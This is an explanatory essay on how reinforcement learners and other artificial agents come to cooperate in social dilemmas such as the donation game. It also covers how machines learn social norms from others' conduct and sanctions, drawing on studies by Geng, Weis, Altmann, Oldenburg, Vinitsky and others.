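A Q-learning program that plays the donation game starts with no concept of cooperation. In each round, it observes both players' previous moves, chooses one of two moves, and receives points. Its programmers could name the moves "left" and "right" without changing its behavior. Because its reward depends only on its own points, it will learn to cooperate only if it estimates that cooperating will earn it more.

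### From defection to cooperation in 17 rounds

After every round, the program adjusts one of its eight numbers:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Here *s* is the situation (the two moves of the previous round), *a* is the program's move, *r* is the points it received, and *s′* is the new situation. The term with "max" is the higher of the program's two estimates for the new situation, discounted by γ. The square brackets contain the difference between the move's value as estimated from this round and the old estimate. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of that difference the program adds to the old estimate. With α = 0.5, the new estimate lies halfway between the old estimate and the value from this round.

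Suppose two copies of this program play each other with *b* = 3, *c* = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. In every situation, both start with an estimate of 11 for defecting and 10 for cooperating. They always choose the move with the higher estimate, and the game begins as if both had just defected.

1. Both defect and get 0 points. They are again in the situation after mutual defection, where the best estimate is 11, or 9.9 after discounting. The estimate for defecting in this situation falls from 11 to 10.45.
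2. The same happens again, and the estimate falls to 9.93. Cooperating, at 10, now has the higher estimate.
3. Both cooperate and get 2 points. They are now in the situation after mutual cooperation, where the best estimate is still 11. The round suggests a value of 2 + 9.9 = 11.9, so the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection rises from 10 to 10.95.

In round 4 both defect, because defecting still has the higher estimate after mutual cooperation. They then alternate between cooperating and defecting. Each time they defect after mutual cooperation, the estimate for doing so falls a little, and in round 16 it drops below 10. From round 17 on, both cooperate in every round, and the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation climbs towards 20, the discounted value of 2 points a round forever.

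*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners playing against themselves can learn a policy called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, if they do not explore and their starting values are optimistic enough. A player following this policy repeats a move that scored 2 or 3 points and changes one that scored 0 or −1. The player therefore cooperates after both players made the same move and defects after they made different ones.

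This policy depends partly on the two programs' starting values. If they had started with 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, they would have defected forever, because the estimate for defecting would have shrunk towards 0 without falling below it. Identical programs always make the same move, so neither ever defected alone. Their estimates for what to do after a lone defection are therefore still the starting values, 11 for defecting and 10 for cooperating, and they would respond by defecting even though they never learned to do so from experience.

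### Cooperation that disappears with exploration

A program that always picks the move with the highest estimate may never discover that another move's estimate is wrong. Most Q-learners therefore explore by choosing a move at random with a small probability, ε.

In one-shot play, the partner has no later round in which to react, so the program needs only one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting. Since defecting always earns one point more than cooperating, a program that tries both moves often enough will learn to defect. Geng and colleagues show that mutual defection remains the only pair of best replies, however much the learners explore.

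Even so, pairs of simulated learners sometimes cooperate most of the time in this game, because each learner updates only its estimate for the move it has just made. While both cooperate, they keep correcting the estimate for cooperating and seldom correct the one for defecting. When the estimate for defecting rises above the other, both switch to defecting, get nothing, and quickly lower that estimate. They rarely cooperate during this time, so the estimate for cooperating hardly changes, and they soon switch back. The two estimates stay close together.

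This can happen only if exploration is rare, that is, if

ε < 1 − √(*c*/*b*)

which is about 0.42 for *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. The starting values must also be optimistic enough. By Geng and colleagues' formula for two learners with equal starting values, cooperation would be the preferred move about 97 per cent of the time at ε = 0.1. An observer who saw only the moves might conclude that the programs had learned the value of cooperating. In fact each of them could earn an extra point in any round by defecting. Their estimates hide this because the two tend to switch together. The same formula implies that the partner defects in about 38 per cent of the rounds in which a learner defects, but in only about 5 per cent of those in which it cooperates. Both moves therefore earn about 1.8 points a round on average, so neither looks better than the other.

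In the 17-round example, the programs' estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation, 9.98, is also outdated. If one program defected, it would get 3 points, then 0 in a round of mutual defection, and then 2 a round again, which is worth 19.2 at γ = 0.9. Exploration would nearly double the estimate, but it would still be below the 20 points for cooperating, so cooperation would survive.

### When the future outweighs the temptation

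Geng and colleagues call a policy stable if the learners' estimates return to it after a small disturbance. They prove that a policy is stable if every move it prescribes earns more than the alternative, assuming the partner follows the same policy and the learner returns to it afterwards. For players who observe only the previous round, two cooperative policies can meet this condition when exploration is rare.

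One is grim trigger, the policy of the unforgiving partner in the first donation-game example. It cooperates only after mutual cooperation. A learner that keeps cooperating with such a partner gets *b* − *c* in every round, which adds up to (*b* − *c*)/(1 − γ). If it defects, it gets *b* once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is better if

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − γ) > *b*, which simplifies to γ > *c*/*b*

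With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 1/3. After any defection, the partner will defect whatever the learner does, so the learner would lose a point by cooperating. Defecting, as grim trigger requires, is therefore the better move in those situations too.

The other policy is win-stay, lose-shift. A learner that defects against it after mutual cooperation gets *b*. Both players then defect for one round, because their last moves differed, and afterwards both cooperate again. The defection therefore affects only two rounds, in which the learner gets *b* and 0 instead of *b* − *c* twice. Cooperating is better if

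(*b* − *c*) + γ(*b* − *c*) > *b*, which simplifies to γ > *c*/(*b* − *c*)

The threshold is now 1/2, higher than for grim trigger because the punishment is shorter. The same calculation applies after mutual defection, when the partner is also about to cooperate. After a mismatch, the partner is about to defect, and defecting too saves a point and restores cooperation in the next round.

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, had already found these thresholds for prisoner's dilemmas in general. In their model, the players take turns to learn, each finding the best reply to the other's current policy. Usui and Ueda checked all 16 policies that choose a definite move based on the previous round's result. Only three of these, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift and always defecting, were the best reply to themselves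 over a range of discount factors.

Exploration changes the thresholds. Geng and colleagues' formulas give the following values for *b* = 3 and *c* = 1.

| Chance of a random move | Grim trigger is stable if γ is | Win-stay, lose-shift is stable if γ is |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | above 0.33 | above 0.50 |
| 1% | between 0.34 and 0.995 | above 0.51 |
| 10% | between 0.39 and 0.97 | above 0.65 |
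| 20% | between 0.46 and 0.96 | above 0.89 |

Grim trigger stops being stable when the discount factor, γ, is too high, because exploration can end mutual defection. A learner that cooperates after mutual defection loses a point in most rounds, but occasionally its partner cooperates by accident in the same round, and both return to lasting cooperation. If γ is high enough, the small chance of this outweighs the lost points, and the learner stops following grim trigger. Win-stay, lose-shift has no upper limit on γ, but it needs fairly reliable partners. Once the chance of a random move exceeds about 23 per cent, no discount factor below 1 makes it stable.

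These conditions concern whether cooperation lasts once the players have learned it. Always defecting is also stable at every value of γ, since a player who cooperates with a committed defector loses a point. So patience alone does not explain how learners stop defecting. Random variation in their experience can help. Geng and colleagues' learners update their estimates after each batch of *B* rounds, and the random error in an update shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*B*. With small batches, a lucky run can make cooperation look better for long enough that both players try it and find that it lasts. The researchers tested this in the stag hunt, a different game in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Learners that began by defecting switched to cooperation sooner when the batches were smaller.

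In the repeated donation game, with *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and γ = 0.999, learners that initially preferred to defect in every situation switched to win-stay, lose-shift. The researchers made all of the learners' moves random at first, then gradually reduced the random share to 1 per cent. These conditions favour cooperation, and a learner that cared less about the future or explored less at the start might never have stopped defecting.

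### What happens to tit for tat

Tit for tat, the most famous policy for this game, is missing from the list of stable policies. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited specialists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, got the highest total score. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, many of them designed in response to the first, and tit for tat won again. It never outscored its partner in a match, but it did well with many different partners. Axelrod noticed that the most successful programs were rarely the first to defect, and he advised people to cooperate at first, retaliate when provoked and then forgive. Axelrod inferred these principles himself, while the programs followed rules that people had written, and most of them learned nothing that would outlast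 a match.

A learner facing tit for tat gets a simple lesson. Cooperating costs it 1 point now and brings 3 points in the next round, when the partner copies the move. This holds whatever happened in the previous round. If γ is above 1/3, the learner does best by always cooperating, even after the partner has defected. If γ is below 1/3, it does best by always defecting. Tit for tat requires it to cooperate in some situations and defect in others, so tit for tat is not the best reply to itself. (At exactly 1/3, all moves are equally good.)

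Usui and Ueda illustrate the problem with two tit-for-tat players, one of whom has just defected while the other cooperated. They will now take turns exploiting each other forever, each scoring 3 one round and −1 the next, an average of 1 point. If one of them ignored a single defection, both would get 2 points a round from then on. Learners discover this because exploration occasionally leads one player to defect while the other cooperates. But a player who has learned to cooperate unconditionally gives its partner a reason to defect, so the cooperation does not last.

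Tit for tat does better when the learner chooses among whole strategies instead of single moves. In another of Geng and colleagues' simulations, each agent in a population chose from 100 strategies, each defined by how likely it was to cooperate after the partner had cooperated and after the partner had defected. The population first moved towards near-constant defection, then to near tit for tat, and then to a generous version that forgave about a quarter of defections. After that it cycled among generous tit for tat, near-constant cooperation and a strategy that roughly does the opposite of tit for tat, while the cooperation rate stayed close to 100 per cent. A close approximation to tit for tat was already among the 100 strategies, so the agents didn't have to invent reciprocity.

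### Reputation and shared surroundings

Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift both work only if the same two players meet again. In a large population, reputation can replace a shared history. Geng and colleagues studied image scoring, a rule that gives players a good reputation after they cooperate and a bad one after they defect. Players learn a new partner's reputation with probability *q*, and otherwise assume it is good.

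Suppose everyone cooperates with partners who seem good and defects against the rest. A player who defects against a good partner saves *c* now. In the next round, the new partner sees the bad reputation with probability *q* and withholds *b*. The player can repair its reputation in that round by cooperating, so the loss ends there. Cooperating is therefore better if

γ*qb* > *c*, or γ*q* > *c*/*b*

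With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and γ = 0.9, players need to see at least 37 per cent of reputations. A player who is less likely to be found out must care more about the future to have the same reason to cooperate.

In the simulation, 100 agents learned to cooperate with good partners, but the researchers wrote the rule for assigning reputations and made the agents always defect against partners who seemed bad. Image scoring is also flawed because it gives a bad reputation to a player who punishes a defector. Other researchers have identified eight combinations of norm and strategy that avoid this, for example by treating such punishment as justified. Geng and colleagues found all eight stable for γ above *c*/*b* when players nearly always see reputations. The agents in this study were also given the norm, and learning a norm from other people's sanctions is a separate problem.

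Cooperation can last even without any record of who defected, if defection damages something the players share. In one version of the game, the benefit of cooperation is 5 after a round in which both cooperated and 2 after any other round. The learner observes only which benefit applies. Defecting saves it 1 point now but lowers the next round's benefit by 3, so cooperating is better if γ is above 1/3. In general, the threshold is *c* divided by the difference between the two benefits. Unconditional cooperation is stable in this game but never in the ordinary one.

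The effect weakens in larger groups, where one player's move matters less. Geng and colleagues tested groups of *k* players who decide whether to pay into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by *r*A in good times and *r*B in bad times, then shared equally. With multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2 and γ = 0.999, their condition,

*k* < *r*A + γ(*r*A − *r*B)

allows stable cooperation in groups of up to four. In the simulations, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as the groups grew.

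### When the partner is learning too

A learner's knowledge of its partner can become outdated when the partner is also learning, partly because the partner responds to how the learner treats it. Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites encountered this problem in 1996, when they tested several kinds of Q-learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. All of them learned to play optimally against tit for tat, but they had much more trouble with each other. The ones that did best remembered more past rounds, kept their estimates in lookup tables instead of neural networks, and explored for longer.

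In most social dilemmas outside game theory, cooperating and defecting are patterns of behaviour that take many steps, rather than single choices. Joel Leibo and colleagues modelled this in 2017 with games they called sequential social dilemmas. In one, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other player for a while. Learners with neural networks mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and fired more often when apples were scarce. To learn to cooperate in such a game, a program also has to discover which long sequences of steps and shots amount to cooperation.

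In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed a learner that anticipates how its partner will learn. An ordinary learner adjusts its own policy, θ₁, to increase its expected return, *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the partner's policy, θ₂, were fixed. Theirs increases

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the step that the partner is about to take to increase its own return. Since that step depends on θ₁, the learner can choose a policy that makes cooperating the more profitable direction for the partner. Two such learners came to play something like tit for tat and cooperated, while ordinary learners ended up defecting. This does not contradict the result that tit for tat is unstable for Q-learners. A Q-learner values a policy by what it earns against the partner as it is, whereas Foerster's learner also takes account of how the policy will change the partner.

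The method requires the learner to have a formula for how its partner learns. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) object that this assumption is rigid, and inconsistent if the partner is also anticipating the learner. Later methods avoid the formula by dividing the players into naive learners that update often and others that update slowly and observe the effects. Weis and colleagues wanted to find out whether ordinary learners could reach cooperation without the formula or this division.

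### A mixed pool of partners

Weis and colleagues use the donation game with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, played for 100 rounds. This game is hard for simple learners because, by Geng and colleagues' condition, win-stay, lose-shift would require γ to exceed 1, so only grim trigger could sustain cooperation. But Weis and colleagues' learners are small neural networks that observe every earlier round, so they can use far more complex policies.

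Each learner plays half its games against another learner and half against a fixed partner. A fixed partner has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The researchers draw these probabilities at random between 0 and 1, so the pool of fixed partners as a whole does not favour cooperation. Nobody tells the learner which kind of partner it has.

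The researchers tried two training methods, and with both, the learners came to cooperate with one another. The first was A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning. In the second, which the researchers developed, a network learns to predict the moves and rewards in a game, starting with 200,000 games between random fixed partners. To choose a move, the program uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each option, and makes the more rewarding option slightly more likely. The network then trains on the resulting games, and the cycle repeats.

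Weis and colleagues explain the result by a sequence of effects, which they reproduced one at a time.

1. **Best response.** They trained a learner against fixed partners only. It learned to work out from the first rounds what kind of partner it had, and then to play whatever earned most against it. Its weights stayed the same during a game, so this was in-context learning, which means adapting to information in the current input.
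2. **Extortion.** They froze this learner and trained a new one against it. Because the frozen learner adapts to whatever its partner seems to reward, the new one could steer it into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. **Mutual cooperation.** They then paired two learners that had both learned to extort. Each pushed the other towards cooperating more within a game, and training reinforced the change from one game to the next.

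Extortion here means rewarding a partner just enough that cooperating is its best option, while taking most of the gains. For example, a player could aim for twice its partner's average score. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 80 per cent of rounds. It then earns 1.2 points a round and the partner earns 0.6, which is more than the 0 the partner would get by always defecting. Two players who rigidly followed this rule would earn nothing, since each can have twice the other's score only if both scores are 0. Weis and colleagues' extortioners avoid this because they also adapt. Each can be induced to give way, which pushes both towards more cooperation.

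The same steps appeared in the mixed pool. Early in training, learners tried to extort each other at the start of a game, and cooperation rose as the game went on. They mostly defected against fixed partners that did not reciprocate, so they had learned something closer to "cooperate with those who respond to cooperation" than to "always cooperate".

Two further experiments changed the set-up, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, learners trained only against another learner, so they had no need to identify different kinds of partner. The other kept the same pool of partners, but at the start of each game it gave the learner its fixed partner's five probabilities, or a signal that its partner was another learner. The learner could then treat the two kinds of partner separately, so practice against fixed partners no longer made it responsive to other learners. For the prediction method,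 the experiment without fixed partners also replaced the initial training games with random moves, which could have caused the defection instead. But A2C had no such initial training and also ended in defection, so the lack of fixed partners is the likelier cause.

The third step was less reliable with A2C. Its extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to defection, depending on the random starting point. The networks' small size may also have helped them cooperate. A fixed length of 100 rounds gives a player who can count them a reason to defect at the end, and the researchers assume that their networks were too limited to exploit this. They suggest that large language models, which already learn in context and train on varied material, could come to cooperate in the same way, but the experiment covers only small networks in a single game.

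### When designers supply part of the principle

Many methods get learners to cooperate by changing what they are rewarded for. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) compares several in which agents reward or penalise one another. The next table applies three of them to the donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, using the settings from the paper's experiments.

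| Reward that the learner receives | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game points only | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | −21 | 2.8 | 0 |
| MATE | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DRIVE | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

Inequity aversion lowers both players' rewards when they are unequal. With these settings, it makes being exploited far worse but barely reduces the temptation to exploit, because defecting alone still brings 2.8 points, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation. This may be why it failed to produce cooperation in Altmann and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, where the same settings also leave defection the better move. In MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, here 1 point. That is just enough to support cooperation with these payoffs, but if all the game's points were ten times as large, defecting alone would bring 29 and mutual cooperation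 only 22.

DRIVE, a method from Altmann and colleagues, adapts to such changes. If one agent has been exploiting its partner for a while, the partner's average reward is −1. The defector reports its own reward, 3 points, to the partner, which subtracts it from that average and sends back the difference, −4. DRIVE adds this to the defector's reward and subtracts it from the partner's, which swaps their payoffs. In experiments, DRIVE maintained cooperation when the researchers rescaled the rewards during training, whereas MATE usually did not. However, DRIVE depends on honest reports, and an agent that sent false differences could cause its partners to be penalised unfairly.

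Altmann and colleagues describe this as adjusting immediate payoffs "instead of relying on learners to infer long-term externalities". A DRIVE learner still learns from reward, but when reports are honest, cooperating earns it more whatever its partner does, so it would not learn to defect even if every partner defected. By the earlier test of whether different experience would have led to a different conclusion, the reward supplies most of the principle. A Q-learner that receives only the game's points passes this test because it learns to defect against a partner that always defects and, if γ is high enough, to cooperate with one that plays tit for tat.

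Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, change how the agent evaluates its moves without changing its rewards. The agent estimates a move's value to its partner by applying its own Q-function with the roles reversed, then adds this, multiplied by a weight *w*, to the move's value for itself. In a single round with a cooperating partner, cooperating is then worth 2 + 2*w* and defecting 3 − *w*, so cooperating is better if *w* exceeds 1/3. This threshold is again *c*/*b*, as it was for the player in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model who cared about her partner's welfare. Here, though, the designers chose the weight. They also gave the agent a second policy that subtracts the partner's value, and a rule, inspired by tit for tat, for switching between the two. The agent has to learn how its partner responds, but the designers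 built in its concern for others and its reciprocity.

Even learners rewarded only with the game's points depend on their designers' choices. Designers set γ above the threshold and let the program observe the previous round, and Weis and colleagues chose the mixture of partners. These choices make cooperation learnable but don't decide in advance that it is the right answer, since the same program would learn something else with different partners.

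Both kinds of learning can occur in one game. Morri and colleagues report that a single agent they designed can get a standard reinforcement learner to cooperate when it would otherwise have learned to defect, even if the agent itself has stopped learning. The agent's reciprocity comes from its designers, but its partner learns from its own points alone that cooperating with this agent earns it more points.

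## How machines learn norms from the conduct and sanctions of others

The learners in the donation game could tell from their own points whether cooperation benefited them. Many social rules can't be inferred from a newcomer's own rewards. A visitor who picks an apple in someone else's orchard gets an apple, and nothing about the apple shows that the village forbids picking it. If everybody did the same, the orchard might fail years later, but the visitor could hardly connect that loss with one apple. To learn the rule, the visitor has to observe what the villagers do and what they punish.

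### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defined social norms by what people prefer and expect. A rule for a certain kind of situation is a social norm in a group if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

1. They believe that enough of the others follow it. Bicchieri calls this an empirical expectation.
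2. They believe that enough of the others think they ought to follow it, and perhaps that the others will punish them if they don't. This is a normative expectation.

A habit lacks this conditional preference. People carry umbrellas in the rain to stay dry, and they would do so even if nobody else did. Driving on the right depends on other people, but the empirical expectation is enough, since a driver who expects everyone else to keep right also wants to keep right. In a single round of the donation game, by contrast, a player who expects the other to cooperate still earns more by defecting, so a norm of cooperation also needs the normative expectation. On this definition, a norm can exist even if nobody is following it, because people may have stopped believing that others will.

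A machine that only watches conduct can learn what people usually do, but it may mistake a habit for a norm. Sanctions are better evidence of what people think others ought to do. Observing conduct and sanctions does not give the machine a preference for complying, and in most of the experiments below the designers supplied that preference.

### Inferring norms from what agents leave undone

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a machine that infers norms from conduct alone. Their simulated agents earn reward by eating apples. Apples grow back faster when many other apples are around them and more slowly when a nearby river is dirty, so everyone gains if agents leave some apples and somebody cleans the river. Three experienced agents follow five norms. One forbids picking apples in another agent's territory,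 and another requires a cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps of finding it more than 30 per cent polluted.

A fourth agent has to learn these norms. It starts with a list of 68 possible norms, gives each a low probability, and can see everything the others do. After each action, it updates the list as follows:

1. For each norm ν, it works out how valuable every available action *a* would be to the other agent in situation *s* if that norm were in force. This value, *Q*, is low for actions that break the norm.
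2. It assumes that agents usually choose valuable actions, with probabilities proportional to exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)).
3. It updates the norm's probability by Bayes' rule.
4. It obeys every norm whose probability has reached 95 per cent.

Suppose an agent walks past an apple in somebody else's territory. It would do this 95 per cent of the time if a norm forbade picking the apple, but only 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If the learner initially gives the norm a 5 per cent probability, seeing this once raises it to 33 per cent, a second time to 83 per cent and a third to 98 per cent. The conduct is informative because the agent seems to be giving something up. This learner can therefore infer a prohibition that nobody breaks, without the examples of violations that the child using the size principle needed.

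The learner became confident of most of the five norms within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that reinforcement learning from sanctions requires. But on average, their learner accepted about nine norms that did not exist along with about four real ones. It found 83 per cent of the real norms, but only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were real. That share had been 47 per cent after the first 75 steps, so more observation made the learner less discriminating.

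Some of the false norms described side effects of the real ones. The learner concluded, for instance, that agents must not move when the river is more than 55 per cent polluted. Nobody had moved in such conditions because the cleaner never let the river get that dirty. Bicchieri's definition would lead us to expect this mistake, because the learner had seen a regularity in conduct but no evidence that anybody cared about it. Other false norms overlapped with true ones. The learner updated each norm separately, so evidence for a rule about 30 per cent pollution also counted towards a rule about 40 per cent.

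The learner made the opposite mistake about the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around to pay, and often failed. The learner could not distinguish a duty that is hard to fulfil from one that doesn't exist, so after 300 steps it gave this norm a probability of only about 40 per cent.

These mistakes matter when agents learn from one another. In a further experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave six agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer. Prohibitions survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because all six agents demonstrated them all the time. Obligations disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from, and agents that were unsure of a norm followed it intermittently, sometimes giving up halfway through a task, which left weaker evidence of the norm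 for the next generation.

Three agents that started without norms also came to agree on some. Each tried out norms it thought possible, the others took this as evidence, and their beliefs converged. Many of the resulting norms served no purpose. The designers had made agents dislike breaking any norm they believed in, so a useless norm could last as easily as a useful one. No agent punished another in these experiments.

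### Learning from punishment

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learn norms from a public record of sanctions, without being given a list of candidate norms. Each entry in the record covers one opportunity for an agent to punish another, and includes what the potential punisher saw just before and whether it punished. The researchers compare the record to gossip, or to a shared database of which drivers honked at whom. Each agent uses it to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent currently sees.

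The classifier affects behaviour through an extra reward. An agent gets a small bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty for punishing when it predicts none. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice the bonus. Agents therefore have a built-in incentive to punish what the group punishes, but the researchers did not specify what that should be.

In one of the two games, agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant them in another colour. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting a single colour. But planting takes time away from eating, and the agents prefer different colours. Half of them get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and usually turns grey after it stops planting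 and eats, so others can see who has been planting and which colour. An agent can punish another by zapping it with a beam that freezes it for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards takes 10 points from the target.

A norm can start by chance in this game. Early in training, when agents act almost at random, they might zap grey agents slightly more often than red ones. If so, the classifiers learn this pattern, and the bonus then leads every agent to zap grey agents more. Being grey now lowers an agent's reward, so the agents learn by ordinary reinforcement to plant red berries. On average, groups with the classifier filled more than half the field with one colour and earned more reward than groups without it, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. They zapped as often as the other groups, so the improvement came from whom they zapped.

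The same process led some groups to settle on blue, which no agent prefers to red or green. A learner in such a group has inferred the local norm correctly, but the norm is poor. An agent that learns only what its group punishes, and not what would benefit the group, could therefore pick up a harmful rule as readily as a cooperative one.

When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, the groups' earnings rose quickly and then fell, so Vinitsky and colleagues froze the classifiers after the first 50 million steps. They suggest that the agents may have forgotten the norm once they all followed it, because nobody was then punished for breaking it and the record no longer contained examples of violations. Another possibility is that agents were still punishing cooperators at random, and the classifiers learned to recommend this. In the other game, which involved cleaning up pollution,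 agents that learned only from sanctions they had witnessed did better than agents without classifiers but worse than those with the full record.

In a 2022 study by Raphael Köster and colleagues, agents could eat a poisonous berry whose effects were delayed, which made it hard for them to learn from their own health that the berry was bad. They learned to avoid it better when other agents enforced a taboo against eating it, because the punishment came sooner than the illness. When the researchers added a second taboo, against a harmless berry, the agents earned more overall. The pointless rule gave them more practice at enforcement, and agents only learn to comply once others have learned to punish. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, so the experiment concerns how agents learn to enforce and obey rules. It also suggests that some of the useless norms that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's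 agents invented might have had a use if those agents had been able to punish.

### Inferring what people value from how they act

People may share norms or values without ever stating them or punishing anyone for breaking them. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain people's behaviour. The program guesses a reward function, trains a simulated player to maximise it, and compares the situations the player reaches with those that people reached. It then raises the reward for situations that people reached more often than the player did, lowers it for the rest, and repeats the process.

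Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied this to altruism. They had 300 American adults, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, play a cooking game. Each player made onion soup in one half of a kitchen, next to another cook whose onions were much farther from the stove. The player could help by leaving an onion on a counter between them, but this took time away from making their own soup. The players did not know that the other cook was a program. In the first round, Latino players gave away 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players gave away 0.14.

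The researchers trained a separate reward function on each group's first round. With an onion in one's own pot valued at 1, the function trained on Latino players assigned 0.27 to the other cook having an onion, while the function trained on White players assigned 0.08. In six kitchens with different layouts, the first function still assigned sharing a higher value than the second did.

Oliveira and colleagues then tested the functions on a problem involving money. At each step, an agent could keep its savings or donate one unit to a poorer agent. Both had expenses, and the poorer agent received a smaller salary. The agent with the "Latino" reward function donated more often, especially when the other had run out of money. To get this result, the researchers had replaced "the other cook has an onion" with "the other agent has the resource" by hand. So it was people who recognised that onions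 and money are alike for this purpose. The learner contributed the number, 0.27 or 0.08, and the larger one unsurprisingly led to more giving.

Oliveira and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested whether Latino and White people would differ in the same way in the money problem. It is also unclear how much of the difference in the kitchen was cultural, because about 78 per cent of the White players were women, compared with 52 per cent of the Latino players, and the researchers note that gender may have influenced how much people shared.

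Even if the values are right, they are not norms in Bicchieri's sense, because the reward function gives the other cook's onion the same value whatever anybody else does or expects. The experiment suggests that people's choices do depend on what others do. Players who received help from the program in the second round shared more in the third, while players who received none did not change much. The researchers trained the learner only on the first round, so its data did not include this change.

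### Strangers and unfamiliar games

A learner that has identified a rule in one group still has to decide whom to apply it to. In 2025, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, described an agent that makes its concern for others depend on what it infers about them. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. It chooses the action that maximises

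*Uᵢ* = *Rᵢ* + Σ *Rⱼ* × *Bᵢⱼ*

where *Rᵢ* is its own payoff, *Rⱼ* is player *j*'s payoff, and *Bᵢⱼ* is the probability it gives to *j* being a Bayesian Reciprocator too. If giving costs 1 and brings the other player 3, the agent gives when *B* is above 1/3. The threshold is the same as for a player with a fixed concern for her partner, but this agent's concern rises and falls with the evidence.

Suppose Bob is such an agent, and he and Alice take turns to give or keep. At first, Bob thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Alice is a Reciprocator, a 25 per cent chance that she is selfish and a 25 per cent chance that she is unconditionally altruistic. Players make the wrong move by accident 5 per cent of the time. The table shows what Bob believes after Alice's first move.

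| What Bob has seen | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Alice gives | 66% | 2% | 33% |
| Alice keeps | 9% | 86% | 5% |
| Alice keeps after Bob kept by accident | 66% | 33% | 2% |

Alice makes the same move in the last two rows, but Bob interprets it differently. If he has just kept, a Reciprocator in Alice's place would think him selfish and keep too, so her move gives him no reason to stop cooperating with her. Bob has to reason about what Alice believes about him to reach this conclusion, whereas a tit-for-tat player would simply retaliate.

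The agent also works in games it has never played, because its rule refers to payoffs instead of named moves. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested it with a program that invents a new situation for every interaction, with different costs, benefits and numbers of options. In simulated evolution, more successful types left more copies of themselves in a population of ten. Selfish players dominated when each pair met only once or twice. From three meetings on, the Reciprocator became the most common type. With nine meetings, it remained so as long as fewer than about 30 per cent of moves were accidental. It also cooperated with strangers it had seen dealing with others, but it tolerated fewer errors of perception, and selfish players won once agents misperceived about 7.5 per cent of actions.

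In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator outcompeted tit for tat, win-stay, lose-shift and several other fixed strategies under most conditions. It sustained cooperation in shorter and more error-prone games than they could.

This agent learns from experience only what type of player each partner is. The designers supplied the types it considers and the principle that it should care about players like itself. Once the agent recognises an unconditional altruist, it stops valuing the altruist's payoff, because an altruist also helps selfish players and therefore isn't a Reciprocator. The Reciprocator's success in simulated evolution shows that the principle is advantageous among the competitors the researchers chose, but no individual agent discovers the principle.

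Researchers have also organised contests to test whether agents still cooperate when their partners change. Melting Pot, a Google DeepMind collection of more than 50 games and over 250 test scenarios, lets developers train agents in a game and then test them in it with unfamiliar agents. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan drew on the collection, as did Vinitsky and colleagues. In 2023, more than 600 people in over 100 teams entered a contest based on four of the games, and several entries beat the organisers' own agents. A high score does not always indicate cooperation, because it counts only the reward of the agents being tested, and in some scenarios they can gain by exploiting the others.

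The Concordia contest of 2024 similarly tested language-model agents, which negotiated and faced collective problems in simulated situations described in words, with partners and settings they had not met before. The organisers reported that the agents' abilities fell well short of what reliable cooperation would require, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Köster and colleagues' agents acquired similar skills only through practice.

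### A crossing where task reward fell short

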